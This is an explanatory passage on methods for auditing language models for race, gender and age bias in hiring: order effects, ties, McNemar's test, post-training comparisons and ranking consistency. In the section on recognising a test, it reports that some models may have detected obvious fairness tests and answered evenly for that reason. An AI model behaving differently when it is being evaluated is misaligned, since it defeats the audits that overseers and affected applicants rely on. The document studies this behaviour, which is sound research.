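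Averaging over orders gives a fair comparison of the groups, but it doesn't help applicants for a real job if the employer runs the tool only once, with the applications in the order they arrived.

### Forced choice and ties

A forced choice makes the model pick one applicant, with no ties allowed. When two applicants are equally good, the model may then choose based on their names or the order they appear in. Rozado's hiring experiment in effect forced a choice, because it counted a refusal to choose as an invalid answer. Invalid answers of all kinds made up only 0.4% of the total.

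Models can often give neutral answers when the question allows them. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and security, should take priority, and let them answer that both mattered equally or that it depended. The share of these neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. One small model, Gemma-3-4B, answered "equal" in about 70% of cases. When the researchers described specific moral dilemmas instead, the Mistral-3-8B models gave neutral answers to nearly all of them. A forced choice would have produced a complete ranking of values for every model, including those that had hardly expressed a preference.

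These rates do not carry over to hiring, because "it depends" is a sensible answer to a general question about privacy, whereas a hiring prompt supplies a job and two applicants. But the study suggests that many forced answers carry little information. Llama-3.1-405B's forced ranking of values had a correlation of only about 0.2 with its choices in the dilemmas (1 would mean the same order). The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the ranking used only the comparisons in which the model had volunteered a preference.

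Allowing ties also has a drawback. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, many models made so few definite choices that the correlation fell to around zero or below. In a hiring test, a model with a slight lean could rate nearly every pair of applicants as a tie, leaving the tester too few choices to detect the lean. The employer might still get biased results later if the tool had to choose between tied applicants for the last interview slot.

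A tie option doesn't necessarily remove position effects either. In the experiment on summaries, when models had to pick a winner, their verdict changed with the order in 24% to 53% of pairs across the eight combinations of model and layout. Adding the answer "equal" increased order disagreement in six of the eight, partly because models called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the new answer, yet when the article came first, it chose the first summary 84.5% of the time, up from 75.6% without the tie option.

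Zarei and colleagues had more success when the models judged each criterion separately, wrote an analysis of both summaries first and could answer "equal". Adding the analysis and the "equal" option reduced order disagreement by 44% to 65%, compared with judging each criterion without either. The verdicts did not become more decisive, since most of the answers that stayed the same in both orders were ties.

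### One hundred pairs in both orders

Suppose the tester at the building-supplies company prepares 100 pairs of matched résumés. In every pair, applicant A has a white name and applicant B has a Black name. The model must choose one applicant from each pair, and the tester asks about each pair twice, once with A listed first and once with B listed first.

| The model's two choices | Number of pairs |
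|---|---|
| A both times | 12 |
| B both times | 4 |
| The first-listed applicant both times | 60 |
| The second-listed applicant both times | 24 |

If the tester had listed A first in every pair, the model would have chosen A in 72 of the 100 pairs (the 12 in which it chose A in either order and the 60 in which it chose whoever came first). This would have looked like a strong preference for white names. If the tester had listed B first in every pair, the model would have chosen B in 64, which would have looked like a preference for Black names. Neither figure is good evidence of a preference about names, because the model chose a different applicant in 84 of the pairs when the order changed.

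Only 16 pairs show a preference between applicants. A won 12 of them and B won 4, and the tester still has to check whether chance could easily produce that split. The position effect is much clearer, since the model chose the first-listed applicant in 136 of the 200 requests, or 68%.

The other 84 pairs could be treated as ties. *Utility Engineering* (2025) supports this, arguing that models that can't declare a tie learn to express indifference by always picking the option in the same position. As evidence, it reports that averaging the answers from both orders, which turns these pairs into ties, makes a model's other choices easier to predict.

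But an order effect can also hide a preference. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a model that values one option at 5 and another at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature zero, the first option always wins, so the model looks indifferent. With some randomness in the choice, the higher-valued option wins more often overall. In their example, it wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when second, or 62.5% on average.

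They call this a fragile preference, and they found examples in real résumé comparisons. In one case, the order of the résumés decided the result at temperature zero, but at a higher temperature the model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other. The tester should therefore repeat some of the 84 pairs at a higher temperature, in both orders, before calling them ties.

Repeating the same order is also useful. A model that chose at random would produce the result in each row of the table about 25 times, so choosing A twice doesn't prove a preference in any single pair.

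### Rating, ranking and recognising a test

Some researchers suspect that the way a model gives its verdict can reverse a bias as well as hide it. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had fourteen models judge requests for charitable aid. When the models rated each request separately from 1 to 5, they slightly favoured Black applicants (by 0.09 points) and Asian applicants (by 0.05 points) over white applicants. When they ranked several requests together, Asian applicants placed 0.067 places lower than white applicants on average, while Black applicants did no better or worse than white applicants.

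In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5). The main test used twelve profiles in each field, each shown under 40 different names. The models either rated an application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applications, with ties allowed.

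The researchers planned 36 comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and of women with men, across each field and form of verdict. None showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white ones, about half of Lukk's figure, and the gap in yes-or-no verdicts was only 0.2 percentage points.

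The first ranking results were too imprecise to rule out a reversal as small as Lukk's, so the researchers added 600 lists of hiring applicants. With these, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 places. However, Lukk found a ranking penalty for Asian applicants and none for Black applicants, so the most precise part of the study doesn't test the group that did worse in Lukk's rankings. In lending and triage, the rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

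Their findings on ties are more striking. When four applications were identical except for names suggesting different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Lukk had found something similar when models divided money between people. The typical model split it equally in every group of requests that differed only by race or gender, but in only 3% of those that differed in the reason for the need. Lukk took this as a sign that the behaviour was specific to race and gender. The hobby result suggests a simpler explanation, which is that models treat applications equally when nothing relevant separates them. (A person's reason for needing money may well be relevant to how much they should get.)

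Equal treatment of this kind is reassuring only if it continues when the comparison is less obvious. Lukk disguised the test by giving each person a different story and pairing every race with every story equally often. The typical model then split the money equally in only 2% of the groups that varied race, and the average gap between white and minority applicants rose from $36 to $121 out of $10,000. Some models may have detected that the obvious version was a test of fairness and split the money equally for that reason.

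To check whether the models recognized the tests, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its own earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request was for. Given a list of possible purposes, the models identified all of the obvious racial comparisons as fairness tests. But they also chose that answer for 74% of disguised lists with no racial or gender difference, so the options themselves seem to have suggested it. When the models answered in their own words, they described 89% of the obvious comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, 2% of the disguised ones and none of the single applications.

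The obvious comparisons that varied only a hobby also reached 89%. Near-identical applications look like a test whatever differs between them, so the experiment can't distinguish ties that occur because the model recognizes a test from ties that reflect equal merit. In either case, a tester who shows a model near-identical résumés side by side and allows ties is likely to get only ties. Testers can avoid this by submitting each résumé in a separate request, or by using lists of applicants who differ in quality and rotating the names among them.

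In the disguised lists, the models never tied all four applicants, and the position effect returned. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places on average. This effect (0.094 standard deviations) was about twice the largest effect of race or gender on the rankings (0.049), although the difference could be due to chance. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that an audit's verdict depends more on how the audit is designed than on bias in the model. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it for hiring in general.

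Rozado's hiring experiment is the main reason for doubt. Vohra and Ravikiran deliberately left out forced choice, arguing that when a model has to order identical applications, position is the only systematic influence on its answer. Rozado's pairs were closely matched rather than identical, but names also systematically influenced the choice in all 22 models, with position balanced. In the disguised lists, the applicants differed in quality, so the models could rank them on merit and the names made little difference. But Rozado's models had to choose between applicants of similar quality, where a slight lean toward women was enough to change the result.

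An employer may face both situations, the first when sorting a mixed pile of applications and the second when choosing between two finalists. Rozado's models are also older, and newer ones may no longer lean toward women. To find out, researchers could give Rozado's pairs to the five newer models twice, once with ties allowed and once without. If the models leaned toward women only when they had to choose, the lean would be a way of breaking ties. If they showed no lean in either version, the models' age would be the more likely explanation.

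## Measuring the gap and comparing models

Rozado's tests of 22 models and Vohra and Ravikiran's tests of five newer ones gave different results, but the researchers also asked different questions. To compare models fairly, a tester has to give them all the same test, turn each model's decisions into a number and compare that number with what chance would produce.

Gao and colleagues did this for fourteen models and published the counts behind every result. They started with 6,007 entry-level US job postings, sampled to resemble the companies in Kline, Rose and Walters' experiment, and wrote four pairs of candidates for each posting. The candidates in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. After a few exclusions, each model judged 24,024 pairs from 6,006 postings, seeing one candidate at a time.

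### From pairs to a callback gap

GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. The other 1,396 were discordant pairs, in which it advanced one candidate and rejected the other. It advanced the candidate with the white name in 953 of them and the candidate with the Black name in 443.

Those two counts are enough to calculate the callback gap. When a model advances both candidates, each group gains one callback, and when it rejects both, neither group gains any. The difference between the groups therefore comes entirely from the discordant pairs. White names received 953 − 443 = 510 more callbacks, and dividing by the number of pairs gives the gap:

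(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

A gap can be large because the model splits many pairs or because its splits are very one-sided. Google's Gemma-4-31B split only 547 pairs, and 65% of those splits favoured the Black name. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B split 3,643 pairs, and 60% of those splits favoured the Black name. Llama's splits were less one-sided, but its gap was more than four times as large (3.01 points against 0.67) because it split many more pairs.

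The same gap can also mean different things at different callback rates. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of all candidates, while the employers in Kline, Rose and Walters' experiment contacted about a quarter. When a model advances almost everyone, the gap in callback rates between groups can only be small. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected roughly 10% of the candidates with Black names and 8% of those with white names, so a Black name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter.

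### McNemar's test

If the race suggested by the name made no difference to GPT-3.5-turbo, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either candidate, and the 1,396 pairs would split into about 698 each way. Chance would typically make the two counts differ by about 37, the square root of 1,396, but they differed by 510.

McNemar's test, the standard test for matched yes-or-no decisions, turns this comparison into a single statistic:

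(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Subtracting 1 makes the test slightly more cautious, because counts are whole numbers. If the names made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 186 is far beyond what chance would produce.

The building-supplies company's test gave a much less certain result. Of the 16 pairs in which the model chose the same applicant in both orders, it chose the white name in 12 and the Black name in 4. McNemar's statistic is (8 − 1)² / 16, or about 3.1, which is below 3.84. An exact calculation, which is better for such small counts, gives an 8% chance of a split at least this uneven if the model had no preference. This is a reason to test more pairs, but not yet good evidence of bias.

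The test leaves out the 22,628 pairs in which GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same answer twice, because they contain no information about which name the model favours. Leaving out such pairs makes small gaps much easier to detect. Gemma-4-31B, for example, advanced about half of all candidates, with a gap of 0.67 points between its two groups. If a tester treated the groups as unrelated applicants, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.46 points, and the gap could easily be chance. Comparing the candidates within each pair reduces the standard error to about 0.10 points, which makes the same gap very clear.

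A tester can use the same reasoning to plan the number of pairs. An 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level requires about 7.84 × *d* / *g*² pairs, where *d* is the share of pairs that the model splits and *g* is the gap as a proportion. If the model splits 5% of pairs, detecting a gap of one percentage point takes about 3,900 pairs. With 100 pairs, the gap would have to be about six percentage points to have the same chance of being detected.

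A non-significant result doesn't prove that the gap is zero. For GPT-5.4-mini, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.48 points in favour of Black names to 0.21 points in favour of white names. That rules out a gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's, but a very small gap is still possible.

### Pairs from the same posting

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. But Gao and colleagues used every posting four times, and something about a posting might affect all four of its pairs. For example, if a model is close to its threshold for a job, the name could tip several of the decisions in the same direction. Treating those pairs as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

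To deal with this, they averaged the four differences within each posting and treated the average as one observation. They also used a cluster bootstrap to estimate uncertainty. They drew 6,006 postings at random, allowing repeats, took all four pairs from each and recalculated the gap. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for GPT-3.5-turbo ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

Grouping the pairs by posting made very little difference to the interval, because each posting had only four pairs and there were more than 6,000 postings. Calculating the interval directly from the published counts, as if all 24,024 pairs were independent, also gives 1.82 to 2.43.

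Correlation between results from the same posting could matter a great deal in a smaller test. Suppose an employer tests 100 pairs on each of ten postings, and the correlation is 0.1. The standard adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1, or 10.9. The employer's 1,000 pairs would then provide about as much information as 92 independent ones. Using more postings would help far more than adding pairs to the same ten.

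Names can create the same problem. The researchers drew them from fixed lists, so each first name appeared in many pairs, and a model's unusual response to one name would affect every pair containing it. They grouped the pairs by posting but not by name, so the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

### Fourteen tests at once

At the 5% level, a test of an unbiased model has a 5% chance of finding a bias anyway. With fourteen independent tests of unbiased models, the chance of at least one such false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For fourteen models, a result needs a p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if the model had no preference) below 0.05 / 14, or 0.0036.

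Nine of the fourteen models had significant gaps in favour of Black names before the correction, and seven still did after it. The two that lost significance were Grok-4.1-fast, with a p-value of 0.019, and Gemini-2.5-flash, with a p-value of 0.041. For gender, the researchers tested thirteen models. Their paper gives the corrected threshold as 0.005 when it should be 0.0038, but the conclusions are the same with either figure.

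The number of tests matters even more when a study examines many attributes. Jalilzade, Kalameyets and Malviya tested 28 models on 1,000 invented candidates and reported that 76% to 80% of professional attributes had significant effects on the rankings, compared with 8% to 9% of demographic ones. At an uncorrected 5% threshold, about 5% of attributes would appear significant by chance even if the models were unbiased. Unless the study used a stricter threshold, the demographic figure is only a little above that level.

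### How the fourteen models leaned

In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured white or male names, and a negative gap means it favoured Black or female ones. "White only" counts the pairs in which the model advanced only the candidate with the white name, and "Black only" counts the reverse.

| Model | Year | Advanced | White only | Black only | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
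|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
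| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67* | −0.18 |
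| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60* | −0.67* |

*Results from Gao and colleagues. The share advanced and the pair counts come from the race test. An asterisk marks a gap that remains significant after the Bonferroni correction. The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to 2024, a year too early.*

The only model from 2023 favoured white names and male names, but no later model significantly favoured either. After the correction, seven of the thirteen later models favoured Black names, and nine of the twelve tested on gender favoured women. The race gaps of all thirteen favoured Black names, including those too small to be significant individually. If the models were independent and equally likely to favour either group, all thirteen would favour Black names by chance only once in 8,192 times. The models are not fully independent, since they judged the same candidates and may have learned from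 similar text, but the agreement still suggests a small shared bias.

Claude 3 Haiku has the largest gap in the table, at 5.80 points in favour of women. It advanced only about a quarter of candidates overall, roughly 28% of the women and 22% of the otherwise identical men.

An average gap may reveal little about individual applicants. Changing the name changed GPT-oss-120b's decision in 2,803 pairs, or almost one in eight, but about equally often in each direction. The model may have been reacting to particular names, or it may have been so unstable that any small edit would have had a similar effect. The design had no control pairs with two names from the same group, so it can't separate these explanations. The model also advanced 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although both used the same prompt and postings. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which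 makes the model's results hard to trust.

Averaging over many jobs can also hide biases that run in opposite directions. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes research in which six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. The average gender gap in screening was close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. A tester should calculate the gap separately for each kind of job, with enough pairs in each.

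Gao and colleagues suggest that models moved from favouring white names to favouring Black names, and then toward neutrality. OpenAI's models fit that pattern, with gaps of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14, but the full table doesn't, since its newest model, GLM-5.1, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. They also report that models favouring Black names tend to favour women, and treat this as a sign of a common cause. But the correlation between the race and gender gaps is only about 0.3, and it falls to about zero without GPT-3.5-turbo.

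That model also provides the only evidence for a reversal since 2023, so the finding could be peculiar to it. The jobs were all entry-level, and the postings listed no requirements to compare with the candidate. The models answered with one word, and the researchers turned off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 family. An employer who lets a model reason first could see different callback rates and gaps.

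### What earlier audits found

Audits from 2023 and 2024 don't consistently show early models favouring white men. The clearest conflict is over gender in GPT-3.5, which gave women higher scores in An and colleagues' experiment but advanced men more often in Gao and colleagues'. The teams may have used different versions of the model, and they set it different tasks, one asking for a score and the other for a yes or no. Their results on race are closer, as one found that Black men did worse than white men and the other that Black candidates did worse overall.

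*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports tests from a 2024 thesis on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini, Mistral and three sizes of Llama 2. The tests used 120 real résumés and signalled gender by changing the names or by adding pronouns after neutral names. Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with otherwise identical résumés. Yet most of the models offered women lower pay, by less than three cents on the dollar across all industries.

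One-word answers are also a limitation, because the models became 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate when the researchers asked them to give reasons. That change moves many applicants across the hiring threshold, and near that threshold a small preference can change the decision.

Other audits found preferences for white applicants. Keita and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which models writing hiring-decision emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, although acceptance rates varied across 820 wordings of the prompt. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Bai, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write short profiles of a white and a Black candidate, then suggest which should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often matched the white candidate with the executive job. On 98% of the ambiguous questions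 in a standard test of stereotyping, it had correctly answered that there was not enough information.

A callback test doesn't include a question like Bai and colleagues'. A model could advance Black and white applicants at equal rates for every job and still steer them toward different jobs. The change of direction in Gao and colleagues' table is therefore evidence about only one kind of decision, and it doesn't show that newer models have lost older stereotypes.

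Veldanda and colleagues (2023) repeated parts of Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment on a few models and found no detectable bias by race or gender. Gao and colleagues point out that the résumés in that study also differed in education, experience and skills, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of a name.

### Before and after post-training

Comparing old models with new ones can't show why they differ, because developers change the training text, model size and post-training together. A better test is to compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the post-trained version of the same model.

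Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, did this for ten models from different developers, all small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They covered 76 occupations, mostly ones that require a bachelor's degree. For each, they wrote ten prompts with a vacancy and two applicants, whose job titles, degrees and skills they drew from real labour-market data. They then made eight versions of one applicant, covering every combination of Black or white, male or female, and younger (22 to 35) or older (45 to 58), and left the rival unchanged. They used names to signal race and gender, and graduation dates to signal age.

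Each model chose between the two applicants 20 times for every version, ten times in each order, for a total of 121,600 calls per model. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers restricted the output to the names of the two applicants. They estimated how much each attribute changed an applicant's chance of being chosen, holding occupation and fit with the vacancy constant.

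| Attribute | Base models | Post-trained models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black rather than white | −0.3 | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| Female rather than male | +2.0 | +3.1 | +1.1 |
| Older rather than younger | −2.1 | −5.7 | −3.6 |

*Effect on an applicant's chance of selection, in percentage points, from Bone and colleagues' analysis of all ten models together.*

Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants by their qualifications. The applicants' fit with the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% after post-training. Race, gender and age together explained only about 1.5% both before and after post-training.

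The change in age bias was the most consistent demographic result. Post-training increased the penalty for older applicants in eight of the ten models, by a median of 4.7 points among those eight. In IBM's Granite 4, the penalty rose from zero to 10 points. Older applicants also did worse after post-training when the models rated applicants one at a time from 1 to 10, though only by 0.075 points.

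Age itself might not explain all of this preference. The profiles listed a current job title and a graduation date but no full work history. A senior engineer who graduated 25 years ago has either taken longer to reach that title than one who graduated ten years ago or held it longer, and either difference could affect a model's ranking. A test that gave both applicants the same years of relevant experience would help separate the effect of age from that of career progress.

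The race result depended on two models. Before post-training, Gemma 3 and Granite 4 chose Black applicants 7.1 and 6.5 points less often than white ones. Afterwards, the differences were −0.2 and +1.0 points. Without those two models, the average change was close to zero. The gender result was smaller but depended a little less on individual models. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3 contributed about half of it, and the remaining 0.5 points was still significant.

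A larger study found that post-training had a stronger effect on race and gender bias. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two applicants, whose résumés explicitly stated their gender, race and disability status. Post-trained models favoured women and Black applicants and penalised disabled applicants. The estimates imply that, between otherwise equal applicants, the models would choose a woman over a man about 53% of the time, a Black applicant over a white one 52%, and a disabled applicant over a non-disabled one 48%.

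In ten comparisons of base and post-trained versions, post-training increased the advantages for women and Black applicants to about five times their original size, and the penalty for disability to two and a half times. These increases are large partly because the base models hardly responded to anything in the résumés. The weights on qualifications also grew, to between 3.4 and 4.5 times their original size, so much of the change in race and gender came from models making more definite choices in general. The disability penalty grew less than the weights on qualifications.

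Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the disability penalty in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developer publishes. Among the post-training examples about safety, those arguing for the equal standing of disabled people were 34% less common than those about gender and 40% less common than those about race. This could explain why post-training helped the other two groups more, but the researchers didn't test that explanation by changing the data and retraining the model.

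Bone and colleagues could also see when the age bias grew in Olmo 3, because its developer publishes versions from several stages of post-training. The penalty for older applicants rose from 5.1 to 10.1 points during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and hardly changed in the later stages. Most of the improvement in following qualifications came at the same stage. This is only one model, but the result suggests that a developer looking for the source of the bias should start with the example answers.

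### Does post-training explain the change of direction?

Gao and colleagues propose that newer post-training reversed a preference for white names that models had learned from text. The before-and-after tests only partly support this explanation.

Post-training moved models toward Black and female applicants on average in both studies, but most of the base models did not favor white applicants to begin with. Only three of Bone and colleagues' ten base models did, one by about a point, and Wang and colleagues' base models leaned slightly toward Black applicants. Gemma 3 and Granite 4 come closest to the proposed pattern, but post-training mostly removed their preference for white applicants without creating a clear one in the other direction. Olmo 3 moved the opposite way, from a two-point lean toward Black applicants to none.

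Bai and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo had also gone through post-training, so a lack of post-training can't explain its preference for white names. If post-training explains the difference between GPT-3.5-turbo and later models, the method or the examples must have changed. A direct test would apply an older and a newer method to the same base model, which neither study did.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the study set in Japan, adds weaker evidence. It found a larger preference for women in Western commercial models with extensive post-training than in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3. The two groups of models differ in many other ways, and the study's design could not establish what caused the difference.

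### When models reject the same applicants

An applicant rejected by one employer can usually try another, but that helps less if the employers use models that all make the same choice. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded when at least nine of the ten models chose the applicant in fewer than half of the trials. Systemic exclusion rose from 5.6% among the base models to 17.3% after post-training.

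One of the two applicants must lose each comparison. If each model independently had an even chance of favouring either applicant, about 1% of applicants would meet the definition. If all ten models always agreed, about half would. The 17.3% rate is well above what independent choices would produce, but far below what complete agreement would.

Most of the increase in agreement between models came from their judgments of qualifications. With the effects of race, gender and age removed, the average correlation between two models' choices rose by 0.377 with post-training, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.092. Agreement isn't a fault if the models all prefer the better-qualified applicant.

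The demographic part of the gap becomes visible when the groups are equally qualified by design. Among post-trained models, 20.1% of older applicants met the definition, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. The older applicants who met it would have done no better with any other of the ten models. Across all eight combinations of race, gender and age, the rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% for post-trained models and from 2.9% to 8.3% for base models.

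These figures describe losses to one particular rival for one vacancy, so they don't mean that 17.3% of people would be unable to find work. They also depend heavily on the question the models were asked. When the models rated applicants individually, exclusion was below 1% in every group for the base models and between 47% and 55% for the post-trained ones. Data from real employers are a better guide to the practical risk. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, found that employers using the same vendor's algorithms rejected the same applicants more often than they would have if their decisions were independent.

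### Audits of newer models

Most of the models in Gao and colleagues' table are small or inexpensive versions, such as Haiku, mini and flash. The results may matter to an employer, who could reasonably choose a cheap model to screen thousands of applications, but they are weaker evidence about the strongest models. Wang and colleagues included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest models directly tested for hiring bias are Vohra and Ravikiran's five, which include Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Those five showed no significant gap by race or gender.

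*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 150 hiring scenarios. In each, the model was told to choose between a white applicant and an equally qualified applicant from a marginalised group. The main test always listed the white applicant first, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared to favour white applicants strongly. After the researchers reversed the order and averaged the results, all six models leaned toward the marginalised applicant.

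Claude Sonnet 4.6's lean toward the marginalised applicant was 0.11, on a scale where 1 means always choosing that applicant. Its lean toward the first-listed applicant was 0.80. Applicants in a pair often differed in race, gender and age together, so the test shows the direction of the preference but not which attribute caused it.

The researchers also asked the models who was likely to get the interview. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the white applicant would be picked, citing evidence of discrimination, but chose the marginalised applicant when asked who should be picked. A tester who asks which applicant "would" get a callback may therefore measure the model's beliefs about employers instead of its own recommendation.

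In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) had 18 models, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose interview questions from a list that included unlawful ones. When a memo said that the company's insurer required candidates without pre-existing health conditions, 41.7% of the questions GPT-4o-mini chose were unlawful, compared with 0.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 followed employment law much better, but this result doesn't show whether it would advance two equally qualified applicants at the same rate.

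None of these audits includes GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. An employer using one of these models can't infer the model's callback gap from that of an older model by the same developer. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini were released only 14 months apart, yet they leaned in opposite directions on both race and gender.

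## Checking whether the ranking is consistent

A callback gap compares two groups. To see how a model treats each of several applicants, a tester can combine the model's choices between every pair into a ranking. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured two kinds of consistency in these rankings: whether the choices within a single run contradict each other, and whether a second run produces the same order.

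Consistency is a good sign in a test of whether a ranking is reliable enough to use, but in a bias test with equally qualified applicants it is a warning, because merit cannot explain the order.

### Circular triads

Suppose the building-supplies company prepares profiles for five equally qualified applicants named Allison, Emily, Kristen, Lakisha and Tanisha. They form ten pairs, and the model picks a winner from each. If it picks Emily over Kristen, Kristen over Tanisha and Tanisha over Emily, those three applicants form a circular triad, and no ranking can agree with all three choices.

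The tester can count the circular triads from the number of times each applicant won. In any group of three without a circle, exactly one applicant beats both of the others. In a circular triad, nobody does. An applicant with *s* wins beats both of the others in C(*s*, 2) groups, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Subtracting all of these from the total number of groups leaves the circular ones:

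T = C(n, 3) − [C(s₁, 2) + C(s₂, 2) + … + C(sₙ, 2)]

Here T is the number of circular triads, n is the number of applicants and sᵢ is the number of wins for applicant i. The statisticians M. G. Kendall and B. Babington Smith turned this count into the coefficient of consistency in 1940:

coefficient = 1 − T / T_max

T_max is the largest possible number of circular triads among n applicants. It equals n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even, so it is 5 for five applicants.

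| Applicant | Wins with model 1 | Wins with model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Allison | 4 | 4 |
| Emily | 3 | 2 |
| Kristen | 2 | 2 |
| Lakisha | 1 | 1 |
| Tanisha | 0 | 1 |
| **Circular triads** | 10 − (6 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 0 | 10 − (6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 2 |
| **Coefficient** | 1 − 0/5 = 1 | 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 |

The two models may differ in only one choice. If model 1 had picked Tanisha over Emily and made the same choices otherwise, it would have produced the second set of wins. With so few applicants, reversing one choice can lower the coefficient from 1 to 0.6.

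With five applicants, a coefficient of 0.6 is also close to what chance produces. A judge who flips a coin for every pair makes a quarter of all triads circular on average. This gives an average coefficient of 0.5, and the judge scores 0.6 or higher 47% of the time. The average coefficient falls to 0.25 with ten applicants and about 0.09 with thirty, so a tester should compare a coefficient with the chance level for the same number of applicants.

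The coefficient is useful only when the model compares applicants directly. If a tool scores each applicant separately and the tester ranks them by score, a circle is impossible. Someone with 82 points ranks ahead of someone with 79, who ranks ahead of someone with 75, even if the model assigned the scores at random.

It also assumes that every pair has a winner. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), a study of language models that ranked texts, allowed ties and found that most contradictions were of a milder kind, in which a model tied A with B and B with C but put A ahead of C. That can be reasonable if the model calls a tie whenever the difference is small.

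### Run-to-run agreement

To compare the rankings from two runs, Pokharel and colleagues used Kendall's tau. For every pair of applicants, the tester checks whether both rankings put the same person ahead:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / C(n, 2)

Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If Emily and Kristen swap places in the second run and nothing else changes, nine pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8.

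A judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a method that shuffles the candidates at random and answers every question according to that order. It never produces a circular triad, but its next ranking is completely different. A method that repeats the same circular choices every time has the opposite problem.

The second run matters because a single perfect order is weak evidence. Ten pairs allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of choices. Five applicants can be ranked in 120 different orders, each matching exactly one set of choices, so a judge flipping coins will produce a perfect order about 12% of the time (120 in 1,024). The chance that the judge then repeats all ten choices in a second run is only 1 in 1,024, because the second run has to match one particular set.

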